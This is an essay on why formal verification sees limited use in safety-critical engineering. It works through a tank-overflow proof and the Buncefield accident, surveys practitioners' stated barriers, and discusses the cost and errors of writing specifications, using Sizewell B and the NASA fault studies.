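# Why formal verification is rarely adopted in safety engineering

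## What formal verification does and how safety engineers work

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking the steps, that a design or program meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what it must do. The specification is written in a language with an exact meaning, usually based on a mathematical logic, so any given behaviour of the system either satisfies it or does not. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) uses sorting as an example. The instruction to return a sorted list is too vague to prove much about, because it doesn't define "sorted". An exact version is that for any two positions i and j, if i comes before j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. Specification languages of this kind and the tools that go with them are called formal methods.

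ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), reduce the task to a relation between two formal objects: a description M of what the system does and a description φ of what it should do. To verify the system is to prove that M satisfies φ for every input and every run. Testing works on a sample of runs. It can turn up a bad one, but it cannot show that there are none.

The third ingredient, which matters a good deal for safety, is a set of assumptions about the world in which the system will operate. *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, a NASA paper (Butler and Johnson, 1993), includes these assumptions in the formal specification. The proof then shows that the design meets its requirements given those assumptions. Butler and Johnson also explain why a machine can check the proof. If an animal is a cat, and all cats are sneaky, then that animal is sneaky.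 The inference stays valid if meaningless symbols replace "cat" and "sneaky", because validity depends only on form. A program can therefore check a proof about petrol tanks without any information about what petrol is.

### A tank that must not overflow

As an example, a tank holds 100 units of liquid. At the start of each cycle, a controller reads the level and closes the inlet valve if the level is 95 or above. While the valve is open, the level rises by at most 2 per cycle. The claim is that if the level starts below 97, it stays below 97.

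Write x for the level at the start of some cycle and x′ for the level at the start of the next. The description of the system comes to two lines:

- if x ≥ 95, the valve is shut and x′ ≤ x;
- if x < 95, the valve is open and x′ ≤ x + 2.

The proof uses induction, showing that the claim holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. The first part is true because the level starts below 97. For the second, suppose x < 97 in some cycle. If x is 95 or more, nothing comes in, so x′ ≤ x < 97. If x is less than 95, then x′ ≤ x + 2 < 95 + 2 = 97. Either way x′ < 97, so the claim holds in every cycle, and since 97 is less than 100, the tank never overflows.

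An invariant is a property that is true at the start and preserved by every step, such as "the level is below 97". The arithmetic for two cases covers every possible filling history, including the ones no tester would think of. Butler and Johnson grade rigour in three levels: writing the specification, proving things about it with pencil and paper, and having a mechanical prover check the proof. The argument above is at the second level, and formal verification proper requires the third.

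### Four kinds of tool

In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, the user writes a description of the system, the claim and the argument for it. For the tank, the argument would be just "use induction, then split on whether the level has reached 95". The machine checks each step, fills in some of the routine ones, and either accepts the theorem or stops at a goal it cannot prove. The unproved goal can reveal a mistake in the claim. Butler and Johnson specified an electronic phone book in the prover PVS and tried to show that adding a number under a name, then deleting the name, restores the original book. The prover stopped at the case where the name already had a number, because the deletion removes the old number too. The claim was false, so they had to add a condition to it.

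Proof assistants can handle infinitely many states and very intricate arguments, but until recently a trained person had to supply the argument. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent twelve years working mainly on formal methods, says this changed sharply with the language models of late 2025, which write invariants and proofs directly in the proof assistant's notation. The proof assistant checks the result independently, so nobody needs to trust the model.

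Model checkers require less from the user, who supplies a property and a model, usually a finite one. The program searches all the states the model can reach, then either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. With levels in whole numbers, the tank has about a hundred states, which are easy to search. If the designer had typed 99 instead of 95, the tool would return a run such as 94, 96, 98, with the valve open throughout. However, the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of components, and ter Beek and colleagues add that many model checkers do not accept floating-point variables or unbounded integers. The user therefore has to judge correctly which details are irrelevant to the property and leave them out.

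Annotation-based verifiers, such as Dafny and SPARK, check program code against conditions that the programmer writes into it. These conditions state what must hold when a procedure starts, when it ends, and on every pass through a loop. The tool translates the annotated program into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. For the tank, the programmer would write "level < 97" beside the control loop and leave the case split to the solver. The result is a pass, an error at some line, or a timeout. Donaldson observes that a failed attempt gives little guidance about what to change.

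Sound static analysis needs little beyond the source code. A tool such as Astrée computes a set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do, and possibly more. If nothing in that set divides by zero, the program never divides by zero. But the tool can raise false alarms about behaviours in the set that the program can't produce. An analyser that tracks the range of the tank's level and takes the test at 95 into account will find that the level stays below 97. A cruder one that ignores the test keeps adding 2 and warns of an overflow that cannot happen. In practice, engineers use these tools mostly to check for general faults such as division by zero and overflow, and less often to prove a requirement specific to one system.

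It also matters whether a proof covers a design or the code, a distinction Wayne insists on. The tank proof covers a design. If a programmer implements "95 or above" as "above 95", the proof no longer applies to the code, because the valve stays open at exactly 95 and the level can reach 97.

### What the proof assumes

Three of the premises are claims about equipment and pipework, and no amount of checking by the machine will establish them:

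- the reading that reaches the controller is the true level;
- the valve closes at once, and completely;
- the inflow never exceeds 2 per cycle.

If the sensor sticks at 80, the valve never closes and the level has no upper bound. If the valve closes late, each extra cycle adds up to 2 to the level. A delay of one cycle keeps the level below 99, but a delay of two allows up to 101, so the tank can overflow. If the valve closes on time, the tank can tolerate a higher inflow, up to 5 per cycle, because the bound is 95 plus whatever can enter in one cycle. In each of these cases the proof is still valid, but its premises are no longer true of the tank on the site.

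On the night of 10 December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling from a pipeline. *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulators of major accident hazards, describes what followed. At 3.05 in the morning the tank's level gauge stuck, as it had repeatedly since the end of August, 14 times in all. The display stayed flat while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was an anti-tamper device. The control-room screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever fitted into the system, and even if it had worked, the valves might have taken several minutes to close. Shortly before the explosion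 the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and the vapour exploded just after six, injuring more than 40 people.

A perfectly verified controller taking its readings from that gauge would have kept the valve open. If the example's flow increased in the same proportion as the real one, from 2 to about 3.3 per cycle, the level could approach 98.3, which is above the proved limit but still inside the tank. If the valve also closed one cycle late, the level could approach 101.5 and the tank would spill, although neither change alone would cause a spill.

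### The safety engineer's work on the same tank

A safety engineer starts from a harm, such as petrol spilling on the ground, and looks for ways it could happen. This is called hazard analysis, and there are several standard techniques for it.

One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. It has become standard practice worldwide, according to IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*. In the procedure described in a University of Idaho textbook, a team picks a component, notes what its designer intended, and combines a parameter such as flow with a guide word such as "more", "less", "none" or "reverse". For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences, evaluates the existing protections and suggests action. At the tank's inlet, "more flow" would lead the team to question the third premise of the proof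 by asking whether a pump upstream could speed up and whether anyone at the tank would know.

In a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer goes through the equipment part by part. The level sensor can stick, read low or lose power, and for each failure the engineer records the effect and how anybody would notice. Sticking at the last value is a serious failure because the valve stays open and no alarm sounds. The engineer might therefore ask for an alarm that compares the reading with the amount of liquid known to be coming in. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system offered one.

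A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to its causes, which are joined by AND and OR gates. The tank overflows if the ordinary control fails AND the separate emergency shut-off fails. The ordinary control fails if the sensor reads low OR the valve jams OR the inflow is too fast for it. If the failures are independent, the engineer can multiply their probabilities at an AND gate and roughly add them at an OR gate. Failures of the two systems are not independent if both read the same sensor. This is why PSLG's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that UK regulators and industry drew up after Buncefield, prefers an overfill shut-off that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge.

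Safety engineers also analyze human error, which the tank proof leaves out. PSLG calculates that someone who performs a task once a week, with a 0.01 chance of a particular error each time, would make that error about once every two years (52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year). The error might be opening the wrong valve and sending fuel to a tank with no room for it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven companies' risk studies of tank overfill and found that human factors dominated some of the estimates in all of them.

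The engineer uses the hazard analysis to work out how much the shut-off must reduce the risk. This determines its safety integrity level, or SIL, on a scale from 1 to 4, which sets how rigorously the equipment must be developed and operated. For functions that work continuously, a table in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives SIL 1 a dangerous failure rate of between one in 100,000 and one in a million per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, reaching one in a billion per hour at the strictest end of SIL 4. An overfill shut-off may go unused for years, so engineers rate it by its chance of failing when needed. PSLG sets SIL 1 as the minimum, which means the shut-off must fail on fewer than one demand in ten.

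The engineer must also choose the level that triggers the shut-off. PSLG gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The shut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which 40 cubic metres come in and the level rises 8 centimetres, so the trip point is 19.92 metres. The proof's induction step used the same reasoning, that the threshold plus the worst inflow stays under the rim, but it assumed that the flow stopped instantly. The engineer allows two minutes and must justify that figure. PSLG warns that the margin may need to grow to allow for surges and for thermal expansion after the flow has stopped. The formal model excluded expansion by assuming that x′ ≤ x whenever the valve is shut.

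Engineers test a safety system before commissioning and continue testing it afterwards. In periodic checks called "proof tests", someone exercises the sensor, the logic and the valve to find faults that stay hidden while the system is idle. These tests have nothing to do with mathematical proof.

All this material goes into a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The evidence can be analysis, test results, operating history or expert judgement, and it must show both that the safety requirements are the right ones and that the system meets them. A machine-checked proof about the controller could be one piece of this evidence. Certification is an outside authority's decision to accept the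 system on such evidence. In *Formal Methods*, a paper from the early 1990s, Barroca and McDermid note that in many industries, including civil aerospace, an agency independent of the developers assesses the system. They think this should probably always happen where lives are at stake.

| Part of the tank argument | Safety work that examines it |
|---|---|
| The sensor reading is true | Failure modes analysis, a separate second sensor, proof tests |
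| The valve closes at once | Fault tree, a justified response time, proof tests |
| The inflow stays within its limit | HAZOP ("more flow"), worst filling rate in the trip calculation |
| The control rule keeps the level below 97 in every case | Review and testing, which cover a sample of cases |

The ordinary work thus examines all three premises, and is thinnest on the one thing the proof settles completely.

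### The puzzle

This division of labour gives safety engineers reason to want both, especially for software, where testing reaches its limits soonest. Butler and Johnson calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a one-hour mission takes more than a billion hours of tests, or 114,000 years. Researchers have had methods for proving programs correct since the 1960s. Yet Wayne judged in 2019 that most people who build high-assurance software, such as that in aircraft and medical devices, do not use formal methods. Donaldson, looking back from 2026, finds "islands of success" in a field whose practical effect was very limited. Some thirty years earlier, Barroca and McDermid had called formal methods "both over-sold and under-used". ter Beek and colleagues partly disagree, describing formal methods as widely applied in industry, from railway signalling to cloud computing,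 but they too write that few developers choose the methods designed to prevent errors or catch them early.

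## How widely formal verification is used and what practitioners say stops them

Nobody knows what share of safety-critical systems have been formally verified, because no one seems to have drawn a random sample of such systems or of the people who build them. Researchers have instead questioned the people they could reach, most of whom already used formal methods or were interested in them. Their answers are fairly informative about the obstacles, but much less so about how common the methods are.

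Most of the questions were also about formal methods in general, a wider category than formal verification. It includes writing a formal specification without proving anything about it and, in some surveys, only running a static analyser. A figure for "use" therefore tends to overstate the use of machine-checked proof.

### What users report about use

*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) presents data on 62 industrial projects that the researchers knew had used formal methods, based on publications, mailing lists and personal experience. People who had worked on the projects filled in questionnaires for 56 of them, and the data on the other six came from published accounts. Quality reportedly improved in 92% of the projects and declined in none. Costs reportedly fell in 37% (about 23 projects) and rose in 7% (about 4). The other 56% had no reported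 effect on cost or no data. Some of the estimates were rough, and one respondent, who had measured nothing precisely, put the extra design effort at about 10% by rule of thumb.

No respondent disagreed that formal methods had been a success on the project. Woodcock and colleagues point out that people who saw no value in the methods were unlikely to be in the sample. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter report on the same projects by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, states that the review "is not a statistical survey". It also notes that three quarters of respondents said they would use similar methods again, yet very few published reports describe a second use. Either companies do not use the methods again or they do not publish reports when they do.

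Davis (2013), in *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, reported interviews with 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration. The interviewers asked whether use of formal methods had grown in the last five years, what hindered it and what might help. Eighteen people (58%) said use in their organisation had increased, eight said it had stayed the same and two said it had fallen. Three of the eight meant that there had been little or no use throughout. The organisers chose people known to be interested in formal methods or experienced with them, and 11 of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's employer. Static code analysis counted as a formal method, so some of the reported growth may not have involved proof.

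*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports a much larger survey, which mainly compared past use of formal methods with intended use. Its 13 questions were online between August 2017 and March 2019 and received 216 responses. Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised it in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters, several of them devoted to safety standards or system safety. Thirty-six respondents had never applied formal methods in any domain, but only 19 did not intend to use them in future. Ten people were in both groups, so 26 non-users meant to start and 9 users meant to stop. In every named application domain, from transport to medical devices, more people intended to use the methods than had used them. The increase came from people in industrial roles, while researchers and lecturers expected to use the methods about as much as before.

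Respondents' stated intention to use formal methods is not a reliable forecast of use. People can say yes to a method in a questionnaire without committing to use it, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler mention a possible bias when people say what they would try. They also suggest that some engineers had already wanted to use formal methods but lacked the opportunity or permission. If so, those engineers' intention was real but had not led to use. Nobody followed up with the respondents to see which of them had started.

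Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) surveyed the most eminent sample in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. They invited 170 people to answer 30 questions, starting with the chairs and invited speakers of a conference series on industrial formal methods and then adding other leading figures. The 130 who replied included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Of the respondents, 64% called the effect of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, 29% a partial failure, and only 3% an unqualified success. But 90% thought the methods would definitely or probably spread more widely in industry.

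### The obstacles side by side

The most detailed account of obstacles comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), which is based on interviews of about an hour each with 30 people who prove programs correct using proof assistants or annotation-based verifiers. The researchers deliberately excluded model checking. They approached 56 people, mainly through professional contacts, and asked each interviewee to describe one success and one failure before discussing general barriers. Twenty-one of the 30 worked in academic or public institutions, but 27 of the interviews dealt at least partly with industrial projects.

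The four studies that can be compared counted obstacles in different ways. Davis's interviewees answered an open question and could each make several comments. The study's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, sorts 120 comments into nine categories. Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked people to rate seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough challenge. Garavel and colleagues listed 17 limiting factors plus "other" and let respondents choose up to 12. Brugger and colleagues dropped one interview and counted how many of 29 interviewees raised each subject.

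| Obstacle | Davis: comments out of 120 | Gleirscher and Marmsoler: rank out of 7 | Garavel and colleagues: share of experts | Brugger and colleagues: people out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and training | 27 (1st) | 2nd | 71.5% (1st) | 19 |
| Tools | 20 (2nd) | between 3rd and 6th | 66.9% (joint 2nd) | 13 (immature), 16 (slow) |
| Fit with projects and working methods | 16 (3rd) | not offered, but respondents added it | 66.9% (joint 2nd) | raised, no single count |
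| Certification | 11 (joint 4th) | not offered | 46.9% (8th) | not reported |
| Scaling to large systems | 10 (7th) | 1st | not offered | 6 |
| Cost | 6 (9th) | not offered, but respondents added it | 26.9% (12th) | 10 |
| Keeping proofs up to date | no category | 7th | not offered | 12 |

In every ranking of barriers, lack of skills comes first or second, and more of Brugger's interviewees raised expertise than any other barrier. Gleirscher and Marmsoler compared their results with a 1993 survey by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and found nearly identical conclusions. People still had trouble with the notation and the underlying mathematics, and still resisted changing how they worked. Nine of Brugger's interviewees said proving programs takes a different way of thinking from writing them, so a good programmer is not automatically good at proving them.

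The lead held by lack of education may be overstated, because many respondents teach or do research in formal methods, and a lack of teaching is an obvious explanation to a teacher. In Davis's interviews, the 14 experts made 12 of the 27 comments on education, the nine novices made 10, and the five ordinary users made two. But the novices' share suggests that professors aren't the only people who see the problem.

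Practitioners complain about tools almost as regularly. About a quarter of the responses on Woodcock's 62 projects mentioned a lack of robust tools, and Bicarregui and colleagues quote one respondent's view that the tools were not for "mere mortals". Tool problems may matter most to people who are close to giving up on formal methods, since Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that users who planned to use formal methods less put tool deficiencies first. In Davis's study, five people said that the tools were not user-friendly, and three of them named no other barrier.

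Whether respondents see scalability as an obstacle depends much more on who they are. It ranks first in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's list and seventh in Davis's, and it does not appear in the 1993 survey. Practitioners and people with more than three years' experience were the most likely to call it tough. That makes sense, since beginners working through small exercises don't see a method fail on a large system. People who had never used the methods in practice, many of them students, worried more about skills.

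The low ranking of cost is harder to take at face value. Only 27% of the experts Garavel and colleagues surveyed chose "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", and in a separate question most said that formal methods pay for themselves, usually in the medium or long term. By contrast, Brugger and colleagues list failure to pass a cost-benefit analysis as the first of their five barriers, and one interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Part of the difference comes from how the barriers were labelled. A Davis interviewee's comment that formal analysis took too long to fit into a project's schedule was classified under "industrial environment", although a manager would probably call it a cost. Training is also a cost. Hardly any of these studies included the people who approve budgets. Davis's sample had three managers of users, and Garavel and colleagues did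 not ask respondents their jobs.

### Maintaining proofs and steering the tools

The findings in the table differ most on how hard it is to keep proofs up to date. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated this the least difficult of the seven obstacles. Five years later, 12 of Brugger's 29 interviewees raised it, and eight complained of proofs that break after a tiny change elsewhere. Several thought verification worked best on code that had mostly stopped changing.

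The two results are compatible when model checking and theorem proving are considered separately. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's sample, practitioners who used model checking seldom rated maintenance as tough. They can often just rerun the search after a change. Those who used theorem proving rated it as tough more often, probably because a person has to repair the proof. Brugger and colleagues interviewed only people who prove programs correct, the group most exposed to this problem. An average over all formal methods understates how serious the problem is for proof.

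Ten of the 29 interviewees wanted more automation, but users of automatic verifiers also described struggling with the automation they had, a complaint that no earlier ranking had singled out. If the solver behind the tool receives too many facts at once, it can slow down and fail even on something trivial, so users hide facts from it by hand or split the proof into smaller pieces. They can also see little of what the solver is doing. Nine people described the tools as black boxes, and one explained that when an attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the tool, the solver or a real bug in the program. Brugger and colleagues conclude that engineers need both more automation and ways to step in and guide the proof.

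### The people nobody asked

The surveys include almost no engineers who looked at formal verification, decided against it and went back to testing, although such engineers could best explain why it is rare. Davis's nine novices come closest, since some of them knew about formal methods but had not used them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler had ten respondents who had neither used the methods nor intended to, too few to analyse separately. Brugger and colleagues reasonably excluded their one interviewee without experience of deductive verification, because the interview was about practical experience. They also acknowledge that the answers may be too favourable, because 17 of their 30 interviewees had helped to build tools they used.

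A large sample does not correct for self-selection. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements reached up to 20,000 people, which makes the response rate 1 to 2%. Their 216 responses exceed the 196 they calculate are needed for a margin of error below 7%, but that calculation holds only if every member of the population was equally likely to answer, which they say elsewhere they could not ensure. People answered because they frequented certain forums and cared enough to spend ten minutes on the subject. Their strongest motive for using formal methods was private interest, well ahead of any demand from regulators, which would be surprising among engineers in general.

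The surveys therefore capture the absent engineers' views only second-hand. Davis's study recorded seven comments that decision-makers do not see the advantage of formal methods over testing, and 58% of Garavel's experts blamed managers' unawareness. However, 38% of the same experts, who are leading figures in the field, said it is "definitely" or "probably" possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods. Fifteen of the experts' comments pointed to systems that people already trust, such as aircraft. An engineer who declines to use formal methods may simply agree that trustworthy systems can be designed without them.

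Two other sources do not rely on recruited experts. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, analysed public forum discussions about languages with verification built in. They also found steep learning curves and poor usability, in posts that developers had written for their own purposes. This is useful confirmation, though people who post questions about such a language have already decided to try it. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes the experience of engineers who were not formal methods specialists. Its recommendations also centre on making tools more usable, but it is a single report from people who were willing to try them.

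### How common use is likely to be

Samples like Gleirscher and Marmsoler's give only a very wide range for the share of practitioners who use formal methods. They estimate that at least 230,000 people worldwide build mission-critical software. Half of their 216 respondents had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants. The share would be about 0.05% if those 108 people were the only users in the world, and 50% if the respondents were typical. They advertised the survey in places where users gather, so the true share is almost certainly well below 50%, but the survey provides no way to estimate how far below.

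Even people chosen for their enthusiasm about formal methods report that use is patchy. This deserves more weight than their satisfaction with their own projects, because they had every reason to give a more favorable account. In Garavel's survey, forty comments said almost the same thing, that industry makes only limited use of formal methods. The experts named hardware design, aerospace, railways and nuclear power as fields where the methods had become established. Brugger and colleagues, who develop verification tools and want people to use them, also describe industrial adoption as limited, and 22 of their 29 interviewees named the criticality of the software as a main criterion for whether verification is worthwhile.

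Some use of formal methods goes unnoticed. Garavel's experts mentioned companies that keep their work secret, and one observed that a successful formal tool usually ends up under another name. Type checking and program assertions draw on formal methods, but programmers use them daily without thinking of them that way. Experts disagree about whether such things count. Garavel and colleagues found at least four understandings of the term in the experts' comments, ranging from any use of mathematics in computing to full proof only. Under a broad definition, formal methods are used everywhere, but that does not make it any more common to prove that a braking controller meets its specification.

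The growth was mostly in automatic methods. Among Woodcock's projects, the share using model checking rose from 13% in the 1990s to 51% in the following decade, while the use of proof did not change significantly. The sample may have changed between the decades, but the difference is large and fits people's stated wish for answers in seconds or minutes.

All of these data were collected before AI could write proofs well enough to matter in ordinary work. Eight of Brugger's interviewees hoped for AI that would generate specifications and proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (late 2025) found formal methods as uncommon in high-assurance software as Wayne had in 2019, but forecast that AI would make verification mainstream. Donaldson argues in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that AI already lowers the expertise a user needs, and cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing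 proofs. If so, two of the obstacles in the table should be shrinking. However, *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a research review, still lists the expertise needed to build a correct model or specification among the barriers to industrial adoption.

No survey from 2026 appears to measure whether engineers have adopted formal verification. The closest is *SoK* (2026), which asked people who build or audit systems based on zero-knowledge proofs about their verification workflows and their use of language models in security work. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing why, so this work is very different from designing safe brakes or fuel tanks. Of the 200 people contacted, 48 replied. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) surveyed people who already used tools for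 checking security protocols. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) asked how often people use proof assistants, but it studied mathematics. None of these studies would detect even a large change in safety engineering during 2026.

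## The cost of writing a specification, and the errors it can contain

Few projects start with the exact statement of requirements that a proof needs. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, note that many systems still rely on requirements in ordinary language, which they attribute to the effort and expertise that traditional formal notations demand. Apart from the notation, much of the work is answering questions that the ordinary-language requirements left open, and often only the people who run the plant know the answers.

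### From two sentences to a specification

Suppose the requirements document for the tank in the first section contains these two sentences:

- The shut-off shall close the inlet valve promptly when the tank is nearly full.
- The operator shall be able to hold the inlet valve open during a transfer.

The specifier starts by making the terms precise. "Nearly full" and "promptly" need numbers, say 95 of the tank's 100 units and two cycles. "Close" could mean that the controller has sent the command or that the flow has stopped. "When the tank is nearly full" could refer to the liquid or to the gauge reading, and at Buncefield the reading was wrong for two and a half hours before the petrol spilled. The controller receives only the gauge reading, so the specification uses r(t), the reading in cycle t. The first sentence becomes: for every cycle t, if r(t) ≥ 95, the valve is fully shut in cycle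 t + 2.

That line contains several decisions about what to model. Time advances in cycles, and the valve is either open or shut, so a valve stuck halfway can't occur in the model. The model again leaves out thermal expansion. Such omissions keep the proof manageable, but a safety engineer should approve each one.

The specification also needs assumptions about the environment. We assume that the inflow is at most 2 units per cycle, as before, and that the gauge is accurate to within 1 unit. Under these assumptions, the threshold of 95 is too high. If the valve is open in some cycle, the reading two cycles earlier was below 95, so the true level then was below 96. Three cycles of inflow can add 6 units by the end of the current cycle, so the level can approach 102 and the tank can overflow. This can happen even if a machine-checked proof shows that the controller meets the requirement. The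 threshold has to come down to 93, because 93 + 1 + 6 = 100.

The second sentence creates a conflict between requirements. If the reading reaches 93 while an operator is holding the valve open, one requires the valve to be shut and the other allows the operator to keep it open, so no controller can satisfy both. An automatic solver can report the conflict, but someone with authority over the plant has to decide which requirement takes priority and rewrite the other. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than contradictory requirements, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. If one page of the specification assumes an inflow of at most 2 and another assumes a pump that always delivers 3, a prover will accept the theorem that the tank never overflows, whatever the controller does.

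Resolving ambiguities and contradictions in an informal description takes a lot of discussion. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) describes how IBM's Vienna laboratory wrote a formal description of the programming language PL/I in the 1960s while a separate team designed the language. Whenever the formalists found an ambiguity or contradiction in the English description, they had to explain it to the designers, sometimes by writing a program that showed the problem. The designers then amended the English, but the new version could also be unclear.

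The specifier still has to find out whether the formula describes what anyone wanted, and at this point it doesn't. A controller that never opens the valve meets the first requirement, and so does one that shuts the valve at 93, reopens it as soon as the reading drops to 92, and repeats this until the valve wears out. A process engineer would immediately reject both controllers but may not be able to read the formula. So the specifier works out its consequences and asks about them in plain language, for example whether the valve may reopen by itself and whether it must open whenever someone orders a transfer and there is room. The answers become further conditions. The definition of "sorted" in the first section is incomplete in the same way, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A complete version would also require the output to contain exactly the numbers that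 went in.

Reading a specification is itself a skill. In the 1980s IBM and Oxford University specified parts of CICS, a transaction-processing system of more than half a million lines, in a notation called Z. Jones and Thomas report that IBM's engineers needed courses in reading Z as well as general ones, and that the Oxford researchers spent significant time on the details of the CICS code. Data from one release showed that developers found more problems early, when they are cheap to fix, and fewer later, a benefit that came from specifying the system precisely.

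### Whether specification is easy

In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990), Hall rejected the idea that formal methods require highly trained mathematicians. Hall argued that formal methods are mostly about writing specifications, and that "the mathematics for specification is easy", no more than any practising engineer should know. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than Hall suggests, and adds that many formal methods also involve writing proofs.

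The tank example supports Hall's view of the mathematics, which only requires adding up inequalities, and Donaldson's view of the writing, since an engineer fluent in inequalities could easily have left the threshold at 95. Hall's claim is also weaker outside ordinary control software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians formalised a recent theorem in Lean. A team of experts needed a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate theorem. Mathematicians state theorems far more exactly than engineers state requirements, so ambiguity can hardly explain why it took so long. Presumably the team spent most of the month on the definitions that the statement depends on.

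Writing a specification is hardest when a project has no precise requirements document, because the specifier has to reconstruct what the designers intended from the code, old memos and people's memories. It is easier to copy the code's behavior into the specification, but this copies any mistakes too, so a proof that the program meets the specification won't reveal them.

### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk shows how much work it can take to reconstruct a specification. It was the first reactor in Britain with a programmable primary protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down when measurements leave their safe range. According to Jones and Thomas, the American company Westinghouse had developed the software without a formal specification. The software had about 100,000 lines of unique executable code, most of it in PL/M-86 and some in assembly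 language. Two informal documents, a high-level set of requirements and a more detailed design specification, described what it should do.

The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, decided that the software needed formal verification. The code already existed, so a team in Britain had to write the mathematical specification afterwards, translating both documents by hand. They also wrote a program to translate the PL/M-86 code into the input language of MALPAS, a tool that analyses code and compares it with a specification. The work ran from January 1989 to 1993. The team grew to more than 80 people, and the project cost £7 million, or about £70 per line of code. Even so, Jones and Thomas call the verification partial.

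Nuclear Electric, which operated the station, blamed much of the cost on the need to translate the documents by hand into a formal notation first. It recommended that future projects consider the review during design wherever possible.

The operator was well placed to know how the hours were spent, and its explanation fits the size of the team. But not all of the £7 million was avoidable. If Westinghouse had written a formal specification at the start, someone would still have had to pay for that and for the analysis of the code. The saving would have come from asking the designers what they meant while they were still designing. Jones and Thomas draw a further lesson about keeping developers and verifiers apart, which concerns management as much as notation.

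### Where dangerous faults begin

Studies of real faults find errors made in working out what the system ought to do, as we would expect if that is the hard part of specification. The studies disagree about how many of these errors there are.

The best-known evidence comes from two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo that engineers found during integration and system testing and that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human error had caused it, and what weakness in the process had allowed that human error.

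About half of the faults were behavioural, meaning that the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. These made up 52% of the faults on Voyager (about 45 errors) and 47% on Galileo (about 57). In other cases, the software left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, the kind of check that could have caught Buncefield's stuck gauge. Other faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, like the tank's 95, and 73% of these were safety-related. The rest were faulty interactions with other components.

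The main human error behind the first three types was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing. Faulty interfaces came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, usually between programmers and systems engineers. The programmers often lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar pattern in *Out of Control*, a review of 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 15 of them (44%) mainly to the specification and only 5 to design and implementation. Another 7 came from changes after commissioning, 5 from operation and maintenance, and 2 from installation and commissioning.

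These findings limit what a proof can achieve, because formal verification assumes the specification is correct. A proof attempt will probably fail if a programmer misread a requirement, but a requirement that nobody thought of will not stop the proof from succeeding. A 2023 NASA study attributed 40% of the errors it examined in aerospace software to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft allow for such errors by calling for ways to detect and survive hazardous software behaviour in flight, including manual override.

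However, coding faults are also common. In a presentation about faults in its mission software, NASA (2016) listed coding faults, requirements faults and data problems as the three dominant types, which together accounted for 82 to 86% of the change requests in each release. Coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. Proof is well suited to finding coding faults, so these figures suggest there are many faults it could find.

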